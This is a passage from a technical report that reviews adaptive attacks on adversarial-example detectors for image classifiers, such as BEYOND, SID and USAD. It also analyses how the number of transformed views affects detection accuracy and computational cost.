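A two-pixel example shows what this removal does. Suppose the best step for fooling the classifier is (2, 1), and the suspiciousness score rises in the direction (1, −1). The full step would raise suspicion (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1). Removing the part that lies along (1, −1) leaves (1.5, 1.5), which to first order has no effect on suspicion. The shorter step still makes 90% of the progress against the classifier (4.5 instead of 5). If fooling the classifier and avoiding suspicion required exactly opposite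 steps, the removal would leave nothing, but that is unlikely with thousands of pixels.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attack on four detectors that no one had yet broken. It had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and escaped detection at an FPR of 5%, with a budget of 0.01:

| Detector | What it checks | Original evaluation | Orthogonal | Selective |
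|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | activations that match a trap planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | the classifier's internal activations | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) | agreement with a second network that transforms the image first | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| SPAM | statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | not run |

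With a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, every attack in the table succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Of the four detectors, SID is the most similar to those in this report, since it compares the classifier's output with that of a second network on a transformed copy. Even with a threshold that rejected half of all clean images, SID stopped only 1.6% of the orthogonal attacks at the larger budget.

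### Later evaluations of the earlier detectors

Feature squeezing, designed by Xu and colleagues, was one of the first detectors in this family to be defeated by an adaptive attack. The detection rates they reported came from attacks that did not account for the squeezers. In 2017, Warren He, James Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker who includes the squeezers in the attack's objective can evade the detector with little distortion.

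Roth and colleagues tested the detector from *The Odds are Odd* against attackers who averaged over its random noise, but the attacks they adapted were poorly suited to evading it, as Tramèr and colleagues explain. C&W tends to produce images that are less stable under noise than clean ones, while PGD tends to produce images that are more stable, and the detector can flag both. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and searched for a perturbation that made the attacked image's logits match those of the clean one. The attacked image then responded to noise much as a clean image would. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, this cut the defended system's accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise as well cut it to zero.

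Yu and colleagues had also tried an adaptive attack on their detector, which combines noise with a test attack. Their objective was a weighted sum of four terms, two of which had no usable gradient. The detector relies on no adversarial image being both stable under noise and close to a decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such images directly, by making an adversarial example that the classifier was very confident about and then moving it back towards the original image until it was close enough to the boundary. Accuracy fell below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

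This last case is directly relevant to BEYOND because Yu and colleagues also combined tests that seemed to place opposite requirements on the attacker, but the requirements turned out to be compatible.

### Why BEYOND's two tests might conflict

He and colleagues argue that no small perturbation can easily satisfy both the label test and the similarity test. Their argument is again first-order, with δ as the perturbation, W as a transformation and x as the clean image:

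1. The attack changes the class probabilities of a view by about ∇C(x)Wδ. To give the views the wrong label, this change has to be large, which favours a large δ.
2. The attack changes the representation of a view by about ∇R(x)Wδ. To keep the representations similar, this change has to be small, which favours a small δ.
3. The classification head and the representation head share a feature extractor, so the gradients for the two aims often point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

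The second step has a gap because it measures how far the view has moved from the clean image, which the detector doesn't have. The detector compares the view with the attacked image, whose own representation has moved by about ∇R(x)δ. The relevant distance is therefore the length of ∇R(x)δ − ∇R(x)Wδ. This can be small even when the perturbation is large, if it has nearly the same effect before and after the transformation. For example, if the attack moves the image's representation by 4 and the view's by 3.9 in the same direction, the two shifts differ by only 0.1.

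To pass the similarity test, an attacker needs a perturbation that survives the transformations, and a small perturbation is only one way to do this. A perturbation that survives every transformation would also tend to make the classifier mislabel the transformed copies, so fooling the classifier and evading the detector need not conflict. The attacker may need a larger budget to find such a perturbation.

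The measurements of He and colleagues fit this reading. Small perturbations made it easier to keep representations similar and large ones made it easier to match labels, but the gradients conflicted less often as the perturbation budget grew. With a large enough budget, the attack could improve both at once. Above 16/255, it broke the detector completely. At 16/255, an attack on either test alone succeeded, but an attack on both did less well.

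An attack that minimizes a sum of two terms can also stall when their gradients cancel, even if a suitable perturbation exists nearby. Bryniarski and colleagues designed their attack to handle conflicting gradients, so its results are a better test of BEYOND than those of a weighted-sum attack.

### How BEYOND does against adaptive attacks

He and colleagues first tried a weighted sum. It combines the classifier's loss, the average loss on the labels of the views and the average similarity of the representations, with a weight of α on the similarity. BEYOND uses a fixed random seed, so the attacker can compute exactly the views that the detector will use. They report these AUCs without giving the budget:

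| Weight on similarity (α) | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.03% | 90.58% |
| 1 | 63.91% | 88.49% |
| 10 | 64.57% | 91.61% |
| 20 | 76.15% | 93.10% |
| 50 | 88.56% | 94.05% |
| 100 | 92.53% | 94.37% |

The attack was strongest at α = 1, where the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 63.91%, compared with more than 98% against attackers who did not know about the detector. The true minimum is probably lower, because the results at 1 and 10 are almost the same and He and colleagues tried no value between them, or between 0 and 1. The AUC on CIFAR-100 barely changed, possibly because the attack aimed at a chosen wrong label, which may be harder to reach on all the views when there are 100 classes.

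They then used Orthogonal-PGD on CIFAR-10, which gave these robust accuracies:

| Classifier | Variant | 0.01, 5% FPR | 0.01, 50% FPR | 8/255, 5% FPR | 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Orthogonal | 88.38% | 98.81% | 13.80% | 48.20% |
| Ordinary | Selective | 79.63% | 97.47% | 8.04% | 40.42% |
| Adversarially trained | Orthogonal | 96.30% | 99.30% | 94.50% | 97.80% |
| Adversarially trained | Selective | 95.80% | 99.40% | 91.50% | 95.90% |

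BEYOND did well with an ordinary classifier and a small budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255). The classifier alone probably doesn't explain this, because the same attack at the same budget succeeded against the Honeypot detector and SID at least 91% of the time. Dense Layer Analysis, the best of the four older detectors at that budget, had a robust accuracy of 62.60% against the orthogonal variant of the attack and 17.00% against the selective variant.

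At a budget of 8/255, the protection nearly disappeared. At an FPR of 5%, BEYOND had caught 82.80% of ordinary PGD attacks, but its robust accuracy was 13.80% under Orthogonal-PGD and 8.04% under the selective variant. At an FPR of 50%, these figures rose to 48.20% and 40.42%. Flagging images at random would give the same FPR and a robust accuracy of at least 50%. BEYOND did worse because it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

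The selective variant was stronger at both budgets. This might be a sign of conflicting gradients, because when the two aims are nearly opposed, the orthogonal variant discards most of each step, while the selective variant keeps all of it.

He et al. point out that BEYOND's failure under large perturbations is evidence that their attack worked, since an attack is probably broken if a defence seems to withstand even very large perturbations. They add that people notice large perturbations more easily. However, BEYOND collapsed under Orthogonal-PGD at 8/255, half the perturbation size at which the weighted-sum attack broke it completely.

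In the comparison, the four older detectors' robust accuracies are exactly 100% minus the attack success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues published. Those rates count an attack as a failure if it produces a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose, so a misclassified image that no detector flagged can count as a success for the defence. If He and colleagues scored BEYOND in the same way, its figures also overstate its robustness against an attacker who would accept any wrong label.

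As of December 2026, no group other than its designers appears to have published an adaptive evaluation of BEYOND. Yun and colleagues ran Orthogonal-PGD on their own layer-based detector but used the published figures for BEYOND. Under a different adaptive attack, their detector alone had a robust accuracy of about 21–23%. BEYOND's designers tried a weighted sum and an existing attack. Bryniarski and colleagues, who introduced Orthogonal-PGD, advise against applying it to new detectors without adapting it.

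A stronger attack might match the features of a clean image from another class, as in the attack on *The Odds are Odd*. BEYOND's two heads use the same features, so if the attacked image and its views all had features like those of a clean image and its views, the image would pass both tests and the conflict would not arise. It is an open question whether an attacker can achieve this with a perturbation of at most 8/255.

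### How much the adversarially trained classifier contributes

The most impressive result in the table is 94.50% robust accuracy at 8/255 with an adversarially trained classifier. He et al. do not report how that classifier does under Orthogonal-PGD without BEYOND, so the table doesn't show how much the detector adds. Their AutoAttack results help fill this gap.

Under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, the four adversarially trained classifiers had robust accuracies of 62–66% alone and 81–84% with BEYOND. The 94.50% under Orthogonal-PGD is higher than any of these. But an attacker who knows about the detector can still ignore it and run AutoAttack. If the two tests used the same budget and threshold, as they appear to have, the system's real robust accuracy can't be above 84.40%, the best of the four results. Orthogonal-PGD was the weaker attack here. It probably had to make the classifier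 output one randomly chosen wrong label, and adversarial training makes it much harder to force a specific label than to cause any misclassification at all.

Adding a detector cannot reduce robust accuracy, so the combined system scores at least as well as the classifier alone. The most robust of the four classifiers reaches about 66% on its own. With BEYOND added, it should score between 66% and 84% against a well-designed adaptive attack, so BEYOND contributes at most 18 percentage points.

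BEYOND added between 8 and 14 points to an ordinary classifier, which has almost no resistance of its own at 8/255. The improvement from 13.80% to 94.50% therefore mainly reflects adversarial training and an attack that was too weak for the combined system.

### Counting success and evasion together

Kalita and Singh also ran an adaptive attack on their consistency score and reported how often it still fooled the model. The attack raised the classifier's loss while penalising changes in label and confidence across the six transformations, with the penalty weighted by λ. It ran for 20 steps against four CIFAR-10 networks, with three random seeds each. The attacker did not know which random noise the detector would draw.

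| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | AUC, attacked or clean | AUC, wrong or right label on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 81% | 85% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 67% | 87% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 9% | 86% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 76% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 67% | 79% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 5% | 82% |

With λ = 5, the detection AUC at 4/255 was 9%, but 94% of those attacks left the label unchanged. The attacker had made correctly classified images even more stable than usual, and accepting such images does no harm. The low AUC therefore doesn't show that the attack completely defeated the detector.

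The AUC is so low because it includes the failed attacks. If s is the share of attacks that succeeded, then

AUC = s × (AUC for successful attacks) + (1 − s) × (AUC for failed attacks).

With s = 6%, the first term can contribute at most 6 points. An overall AUC of 9% could therefore come from a detector that perfectly separates every successful attack from the clean images, or from one that misses them all. The last column of the table suggests that the score kept some of its value. Among the attacked images, wrong predictions still tended to have lower consistency than right ones, with an AUC of 86%, compared with 50% for softmax confidence at the same setting. With so few successful attacks, though, many of these wrong predictions were probably ordinary mistakes by the model.

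The setting λ = 1 is more worrying for a defender. At 8/255, 86% of the attacks still changed the label, and the detection AUC fell from 76% to 67%. At 4/255, 70% succeeded, and the AUC was also 67%. By the same formula, the AUC for the successful attacks at 4/255 could be between 53% and 96%, so the overall AUC is still little help in estimating how many of them a detector would catch at a usable threshold.

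Kalita and Singh conclude that under this one objective, the attacker can fool the model or keep the views stable, but rarely both. They did not test stronger objectives and do not claim that the score is robust. The result at λ = 5 looks like a clear case of perturbation waste, since the attack made the images far more stable than necessary and left the label unchanged. An attack that pursued one aim at a time might do much better, as Orthogonal-PGD did against SID.

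Bryniarski and colleagues report a more useful measure, the share of all attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector's threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report a close approximation, the share of successful attacks that the detector accepts, since at least 96% of their attacks fooled the classifier. Their detector uses no transformed copies. It is a second network, trained on adversarial examples, that checks how much probability it gives to the classifier's label. When they aimed PGD at both networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the detector accepted 57.23% of the successful attacks at an FPR of about 5%, although its AUC was 79.10%.

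That is still far better than the 97–100% that got past detectors based on confidence or feature distance across three sets of images. Most of the improvement came from the adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 run, leaving it out cut the AUC from 81.66% to 0.98%. The second network starts as a copy of the classifier, so without that training the two would have much the same weaknesses. BEYOND's self-supervised model should share fewer of them. Adversarial training did not protect against every kind of perturbation. When the attack limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, 95.63% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 evaded detection.

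## How detection accuracy changes with the number of views

A detector that uses only one view can be wrong by chance, because a crop sometimes changes the predicted label of a clean photograph and an attack sometimes survives a crop. Extra views average out these errors, and would do so quickly if each view were an independent test.

Suppose that a view disagrees with the original label with probability 0.05 on a clean image and 0.40 on an attacked one. The clean rate is realistic: Kalita and Singh measured an average of 5.4% for their six mild transformations on frozen CNNs. The attacked rate is invented. The detector counts the disagreements, as in the flip score of *AEGIS*, and flags the image if there are at least t of them. For independent views, the chance of this is

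P(X ≥ t) = Σ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(K − j), summed from j = t to K,

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j views out of K. Setting p to 0.05 gives the FPR, and setting it to 0.40 gives the TPR.

With five views, flagging at a single disagreement gives an FPR of 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%, which is too high. Flagging at two gives

- FPR = 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 2.3%
- TPR = 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 66.3%.

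The next table does the same for other values of K. The last two columns use stricter thresholds.

| K | Flag at | FPR | TPR | TPR with FPR at most 1% | TPR with FPR at most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 66.3% | 31.7% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 83.3% | 61.8% | 36.7% |
| 25 | 4 | 3.4% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.8% |

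At a false positive rate of 5%, using more than 25 views barely improves detection accuracy. At 0.01%, a more realistic limit when attacks are rare, going from 25 views to 50 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points.

The TPR doesn't rise smoothly with the number of views, because the threshold has to be a whole number. Seven views with a threshold of two catch 84% of attacks at an FPR of 4.4%. With eight views, the same threshold gives an FPR of 5.7%, which is too high, so the threshold has to go up to three and the TPR drops to 68%. A graded score, such as the average change in confidence, avoids these jumps.

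### Correlated views

Views of the same image are not independent tests, because they show the same object, carry the same perturbation and pass through the same model. If one crop leaves the label unchanged, another probably will too.

Let the score of a single view have variance σ² across images, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two views. The variance of the sum of K scores consists of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

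[Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

The second term shrinks as K grows, but the first does not depend on K, so the variance never falls below ρσ². K correlated views give the same variance as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number can't exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, even a thousand views are equivalent to fewer than 3.4 independent ones.

Turning this into a detection rate takes a few more assumptions. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, with the same variance and correlation for clean and attacked images, and that one view again catches 40% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. The attack must then shift the average score by 1.39σ, and the TPR with K views is

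Φ(1.39/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| K | Variance, ρ = 0.3 (σ² = 1) | Equivalent independent views | TPR, ρ = 0.3 | TPR, independent views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.440 | 2.3 | 67% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.370 | 2.7 | 74% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.314 | 3.2 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| No limit | 0.300 | 3.3 | 81% | 100% |

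(The last column is higher than in the binomial example because a graded score carries more information than a yes-or-no vote.)

Going from 5 views to 50 reduces the variance by 29%, whereas it would fall by 90% if the views were independent. The first five views raise the true positive rate from 40% to 67%, and the next 45 add 12 percentage points.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Under the same formula, five views with ρ = 0.1 have a variance of 0.28, which is lower than any number of views can reach with ρ = 0.3, and their TPR would be 84%. Five views that fail on different images may therefore improve detection more than fifty that tend to fail on the same ones.

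### Clean images that are always unstable

Part of the correlation comes from differences between images. The predicted label of a clean photograph near a decision boundary may change under many transformations, while that of a typical photograph rarely changes. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, the rank correlation between an image's margin and the share of views that kept its label averaged 0.55.

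An example shows how much damage a few such images can do. Keep the average disagreement rate on clean images at 5%, but suppose that 6% of them are unstable and disagree in half of their views, while the other 94% disagree in only about 2%. Attacked images still disagree in 40%. The best thresholds with an FPR of at most 5% are now:

| K | Flag at | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5.0% | 62% |
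| 25 | 11 | 4.7% | 41% |
| 50 | 23 | 4.6% | 23% |

Here extra views make the detector worse. They give a more precise estimate of each image's disagreement rate, and unstable clean images have a higher true rate than attacked ones. The threshold has to be raised until some of the unstable clean images pass, and at that level most attacked images pass too.

If only 4% of clean images were unstable in this way, a detector using 50 views could flag all of them and stay within an FPR of 5%, so it would catch nearly every attack. At an FPR of 1%, it could not flag them all and would catch less than 2% of attacks. The outcome in this example depends on whether the share of unstable clean images is larger than the permitted FPR. Stability varies more gradually across real images, but the same difficulty arises whenever some clean images are less stable than typical attacked ones.

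BEYOND's label test has a similar problem on ImageNet, because its second model is much less accurate than the classifier. When only the classifier labels a clean image correctly, the two models' labels will probably disagree in most views, and adding views doesn't make the second model more accurate. The similarity test avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels.

Extra views may be more useful on clean images if the system averages their predictions instead of measuring disagreement. For networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh averaged the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. This average detected the networks' errors with an AUC of 93.9%, higher than single-pass confidence (92.0%) or their consistency score. They did not report how well it detects attacks.

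### Different kinds of view

In the binomial example, every view has the same disagreement rate, but the rates for real transformations vary widely. For frozen CNNs on clean CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh measured label changes of 2.5% for contrast, 6.1% for noise, 9.1% for blur, 9.8% for rotation and 21.7% for JPEG compression. If a detector weights all views equally when it counts disagreements, JPEG compression will cause many of its false alarms.

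The transformations ranked differently on the retinal scans, where noise changed 21.9% of labels, blur 14.9% and JPEG compression only 2.3%. The 2° rotation changed none, because it moved no pixels in these 28 × 28 pixel images. The detector therefore ran a forward pass on an exact copy of the input, so it had only five distinct views instead of six.

They also ranked their models by average consistency, first with all six transformations and then with fewer, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.44 with one transformation, 0.68 with three and 0.88 with five. Some of this rise is automatic, because any five transformations include most of the full six. The low value for single transformations still suggests that one kind of view is a poor substitute for another.

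Whether a second kind of view helps detection seems to depend on the attack. Bahat and colleagues gained almost nothing by combining transformations, but they tested this on C&W attacks, which a single flip already detected well. Liu and colleagues tested nine transformations one at a time on 1,440 ImageNet pictures, half of them attacked. The transformations generally worked well against C&W but only moderately against FGSM and BIM, and it was difficult to set a good threshold. They concluded that no single transformation was reliable enough, so they combined several.

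Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, suggest improving the score instead of adding views. They point out that a random transformation adds uncertainty, which a detector should ideally average out over many views, but that this takes more computation. Their own detector uses one random perturbation and a score that separates clean from attacked images more clearly. Under the normal model above, with ρ = 0.3, a single view would match 50 views if its score put clean and attacked images about 1.8 times as far apart.

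### BEYOND and CADet against ordinary attacks

He et al. tested BEYOND with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 80 views against PGD at several perturbation budgets. Detection generally improved with more views and levelled off at about 50. They published the results as curves, without a table of values.

They also say that an operator who wants to reduce computation can use fewer views without losing much performance. If so, the curve must already be fairly flat somewhat below 50 views. Both statements fit the correlation formula, in which most of the possible improvement comes from the first few views. The advice to use fewer views is based only on results for ordinary PGD attacks.

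*CADet* (2022) reports a similar result with a detector for attacked images and images of unfamiliar classes. The detector also makes 50 random views and uses a self-supervised model, but it compares the views with one another as well as with views of 300 stored clean images. On ImageNet, its AUC was 94.9% for PGD, 95.9% for C&W and 97.6% for FGSM. *CADet* plots AUC against the number of views and concludes that using fewer might not hurt performance significantly.

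An image's fifty views form 1,225 pairs, and the average similarity over these pairs was 0.972 for clean ImageNet pictures and 0.954 for pictures attacked with PGD. The standard deviation among clean pictures was about 0.009, so the two averages are about two standard deviations apart. Because each picture's score already averages over so many pairs, most of the remaining spread probably comes from real differences between pictures, which more views would not remove.

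### BEYOND against an adaptive attack

The effect of K reversed when the attacker knew about the detector. He et al. ran their adaptive attack at 8/255 for the same five values of K and found it less effective when BEYOND used fewer views, a result they call counterintuitive.

They suggest that extra views may help the attacker because BEYOND has only four types of transformation, so the added views differ only in their settings. With a small, varied set of views, the attack has to satisfy several dissimilar requirements at once. Enlarging the set adds near-duplicates, which give the attack plenty of information about how to stay effective under each type of transformation. As an illustration, they show 50 views of one picture, some of which look much alike.

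Many of the views are similar. Each view is either flipped horizontally or not, and either converted to greyscale or not, which gives four combinations. Among 50 views, at least 13 must share the same combination and differ only in crop and colour jitter. Because near-duplicates are highly correlated, they would also explain why detection of ordinary attacks levels off.

They do not fully explain why the 50-view detector would be easier to beat. If the 5 views are among the 50, an attacker facing the smaller detector could run the attack against all 50. A perturbation that keeps the predictions on nearly all 50 views consistent will usually do the same for nearly all of the 5, and so pass both detectors. The smaller detector should therefore have little or no advantage against the best possible attack.

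The measured advantage may instead reflect a weakness in He and colleagues' attack, which follows the average gradient over the views. With 50 views, this average is a fairly steady guide to which perturbations still work after cropping and recolouring in general, but with five it is more erratic and the search may stall. They also appear to have used the same weight on similarity throughout, although the best weight may change with K.

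Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Take the images produced by the attack on 50 views and submit them to the 5-view detector. If they get through more often than images made for the 5-view detector, the attack on five views was too weak.
- Keep K at 50 and add new types of transformation, such as rotation, blur and noise. If near-duplicates are the cause, the more varied set should be harder to beat.
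- Keep K at 5 and compare five varied views with five near-duplicates. On He and colleagues' explanation, the advantage of a small set should disappear when its views are alike.
- Repeat the test with Orthogonal-PGD, more steps and a separately tuned weight for every K.

Until someone runs such tests, the result is weak evidence that using fewer views protects against informed attackers. It is better evidence against assuming that more crops and colour changes will make BEYOND resistant to adaptive attacks.

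### The trade-off between copies and running time in USAD

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, give exact figures for both detection and running time. Their method tests a batch of inputs together and decides whether the batch as a whole looks different from clean data. The part that uses transformed copies works as follows:

1. Make K copies of every image by adding slight Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1/255.
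2. Run the classifier on the copies and record the features in its penultimate layer.
3. For each image, compute the covariance matrix of these features, which describes how much they vary under noise and which ones vary together.
4. Measure how far the covariance matrices of the batch differ from those of a reference set of clean images.
5. Shuffle the images between the two groups 100 times and measure the difference each time. Flag the batch if the original difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

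They varied K on CIFAR-10 with 100 reference images and batches of 10, all attacked with PGD at 4/255:

| Noisy copies per image (K) | Attacked batches flagged | Clean batches flagged | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.8% | 6.1% | 0.239 s |
| 100 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 0.374 s |
| 200 | 49.8% | 5.4% | 0.643 s |

The running time is about 0.1 seconds plus 0.0027 seconds per copy. Increasing the number of copies from 50 to 100 adds 0.135 seconds and raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points. Increasing it from 100 to 200 adds 0.269 seconds but doesn't improve detection. Zhou and colleagues recommend 100 copies as a good compromise, although they used 200 in their other experiments.

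Accuracy levels off at a higher number of copies than it does for BEYOND, perhaps because the method estimates a covariance matrix from the copies, which takes more samples than estimating a single proportion or average. The noise is also very slight, so each copy may provide little information by itself.

Adding images to the batch improved detection much more than adding noisy copies of each image. With K at 200, the method flagged 48.6% of attacked batches of 10 images, 82.8% of batches of 20 and 95.8% of batches of 30. Doubling the batch size and doubling K both double the total number of noisy copies, but a new image provides independent evidence, while another copy of the same image mostly repeats the evidence from earlier copies.

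A larger batch only helps if the attacker sends many attacked images close together. With batches of 50, the detection rate was 99.6% when every image was attacked, 35.6% when 40% of the images were clean, and 6.6% when 80% were clean, which is barely above the false alarm rate. If an attacker sends one image among ordinary traffic, a larger batch makes the attack harder to detect.

The full USAD method also compares how widely the features of a batch are spread, which requires no noisy copies. Against ordinary PGD, this spread measure alone flagged every batch of 10, so the copies were unnecessary, but they helped when the attacker targeted the detector. When each attack targeted the measure being tested, the spread measure flagged 18.6% of batches of 10, the noisy copies 38.8%, and the two together 81.8%. Zhou and colleagues varied K only for ordinary PGD, so it is unknown whether 100 copies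 are also enough against attacks that target the detector.

### The missing curve at a low false positive rate

An operator choosing K needs to know how the TPR changes with it at a fixed, low FPR. Few papers report this. He and colleagues report TPRs at FPRs of 5% and 3%, but only for 50 views, and *CADet* plots only the AUC. Yun and colleagues found that varying the number of learned transformations from one to four changed the AUC by less than half a point, but the AUC is a poor guide to the TPR at a low FPR. Zhou and colleagues hold the FPR near 5%, but they test batches and only three values of K. For single images, Xu and colleagues compared one squeezer with three at an FPR of about 5%, which covers only two values of K.

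The AUC is a poor substitute for the TPR at a fixed FPR because it can look nearly flat while the TPR is still rising. In the normal model with ρ = 0.3, going from 5 views to 50 raises the AUC from 93.1% to 96.0%, but it raises the TPR from 67% to 80% at an FPR of 5%, and from 41% to 56% at an FPR of 1%.

For ordinary attacks, measuring detection accuracy at different numbers of views (K) would take little extra work. A researcher could run the detector once with 80 views, store the outputs, and randomly draw smaller sets of views from them. Each K needs its own threshold, chosen on clean images outside the test set. The researcher could also use the stored outputs to directly measure the correlation between views and the share of clean images that are unstable under nearly all of them. Adaptive attacks take more work because the researcher has to rerun the attack for each K, targeting that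 version of the detector.

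## What the extra views cost in computation

A detector checks every input, so when attacks are rare, nearly all the extra computation is used on clean inputs. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 inputs and 100 attacks, BEYOND would make 51 million extra forward passes to catch about 93 attacks, or roughly 550,000 passes per attack caught.

Running the model on the views usually takes the most computation. The detector also needs some computation to create the views and, once before use, to set its thresholds. It may also need to keep a second model in memory.

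### Making the views

Liu, DiValentin and colleagues, in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*, timed three transformations written in Python on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight GPUs:

| Images | Colour reduction | JPEG compression | Swirl | All three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms | 1.4 ms | 3.8 ms |
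| ImageNet (299 × 299 pixels) | 13 ms | 80 ms | 46 ms | 138 ms |

At this speed, a detector that made 50 JPEG views one after another would take about 84 ms for a CIFAR-10 image and 4 seconds for an ImageNet image before running the model on any view. Flips, crops and brightness changes can be much faster because they are simple array operations that a GPU can apply to a whole batch.

The last column describes a chain of transformations, each applied to the output of the one before. Applying three transformations in a chain takes longer than applying one, but the chain produces a single view and so adds only one forward pass.

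### Operations and delay

If the detector reuses the classifier, running it on the input and K extra views takes K + 1 times as many operations as running it on the input alone. The delay can grow much less, because the views don't depend on one another and a GPU can process them as a batch. A single small image leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle, and the extra views can use them.

Suppose a GPU takes 4 ms for any batch of up to 32 small images, and 0.125 ms per image for larger batches. With 50 views, the figures would be:

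| | Classifier alone | With 50 views |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per input | 1 | 51 |
| Delay for a single input | 4 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Maximum inputs per second | 8,000 | 157 |

A person who submits one image would hardly notice the difference, but the operator of a busy service would need 51 times as many GPUs. Such a service already fills its batches with other people's inputs, so every extra view takes the place of an input.

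Batching stops reducing the delay once the views fill the GPU, which happens sooner with larger images or larger models. If four images were enough to fill it in this example, the 51 passes would take 51 ms. The timings for USAD, the batch test of Zhou and colleagues, look like those of a GPU that is already full, since each further noisy copy added the same 0.00027 seconds or so all the way from 50 copies per image to 200. (One more copy of all ten images in a batch took 0.0027 seconds.)

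Batching also doesn't help when each pass depends on the result of the previous one. For example, the test attack in Yu and colleagues' detector can take up to about 1,200 sequential steps per image.

### Memory and setup

A detector that reuses the classifier adds no weights, but BEYOND's self-supervised model for CIFAR-10 has 20.62 million parameters, which take about 82 MB as 32-bit numbers. Layer outputs also take up memory, which grows with the batch size. On ImageNet, where BEYOND uses a ResNet-50, a single early layer produces about 800,000 numbers per image, which take 3.2 MB for one image and 164 MB for a batch of 51.

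Setting a threshold takes K + 1 passes for every clean calibration image. An FPR of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 images, so BEYOND would make about 510,000 passes. On CIFAR-10, this probably takes minutes on a modern GPU, and the operator has to repeat it only when the classifier or the source of the images changes. Training a self-supervised model takes far longer, but He et al. did not have to train one because they used models that other groups had already trained.

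### Why seven passes can take fifteen times as long

Kalita and Singh measured how much their six-transformation detector slowed classification on a laptop with an RTX 4050 GPU. The detector needs seven passes through the classifier, but it took 7.9 times as long as the classifier alone with VGG-16 and 15.2 times as long with MobileNetV2. They summarise this as 8 to 15 times the compute, although the networks' own operations rise only sevenfold, and they do not explain the additional slowdown.

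Let t be the time for one ordinary classification and c the time the detector spends on anything besides the seven passes. The slowdown is then

(7t + c)/t = 7 + c/t.

By this formula, c is 0.9 times t for VGG-16 and 8.2 times t for MobileNetV2. Both networks use the same transformations, so c may be about the same for both. If so, a pass through VGG-16 would take about nine times as long as one through MobileNetV2. This is plausible, because VGG-16 is a large, older network and MobileNetV2 is a small one designed for phones. The slowdown would then be greater for MobileNetV2 mainly because its passes are quick, so preparing the views takes longer than running them.

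Several kinds of work could contribute to c:

- The detector applies all six transformations at the image's original size, and software often runs JPEG compression and rotation on the main processor instead of the GPU.
- It then enlarges each view to 224 × 224 pixels and moves it to the GPU. This adds to c if the timing of the classifier alone left these steps out.
- The GPU may stand idle while it waits for the next view.
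- The detector has to compare the outputs, though this should take little time.

Kalita and Singh also used mixed precision, which speeds up a network by doing much of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. This shortens the passes but not the preparation, so it raises the ratio. If the passes through VGG-16 took half as long and c stayed the same, the slowdown would rise from 7.9 to 8.8.

Making the views on the GPU, or preparing them while the GPU works on the previous image, would bring the slowdown closer to sevenfold. Whether it could fall below that depends on the batch size used for the timings, which Kalita and Singh do not report. If the classifier alone already ran in full batches, sevenfold is the minimum. If it processed one image at a time, a detector that batched its seven passes could have a smaller slowdown.

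### BEYOND's published costs

He et al. compare BEYOND with two other defences and with adversarially trained classifiers. One GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. The "Overall" column is the product of the other three columns.

| Method | GFLOPs | Parameters (millions) | Time (s) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 1.12 | 16.512 |
| Latent Neighborhood Graph | 0.286 | 8.33 | 9.22 | 20.521 |
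| Mao and colleagues' purification method | 5.25 | 38.12 | 38.46 | 7,697 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, 70 layers | 38.8 | 254.44 | 1.21 | 11,945 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, 106 layers | 60.57 | 396.23 | 1.24 | 29,760 |

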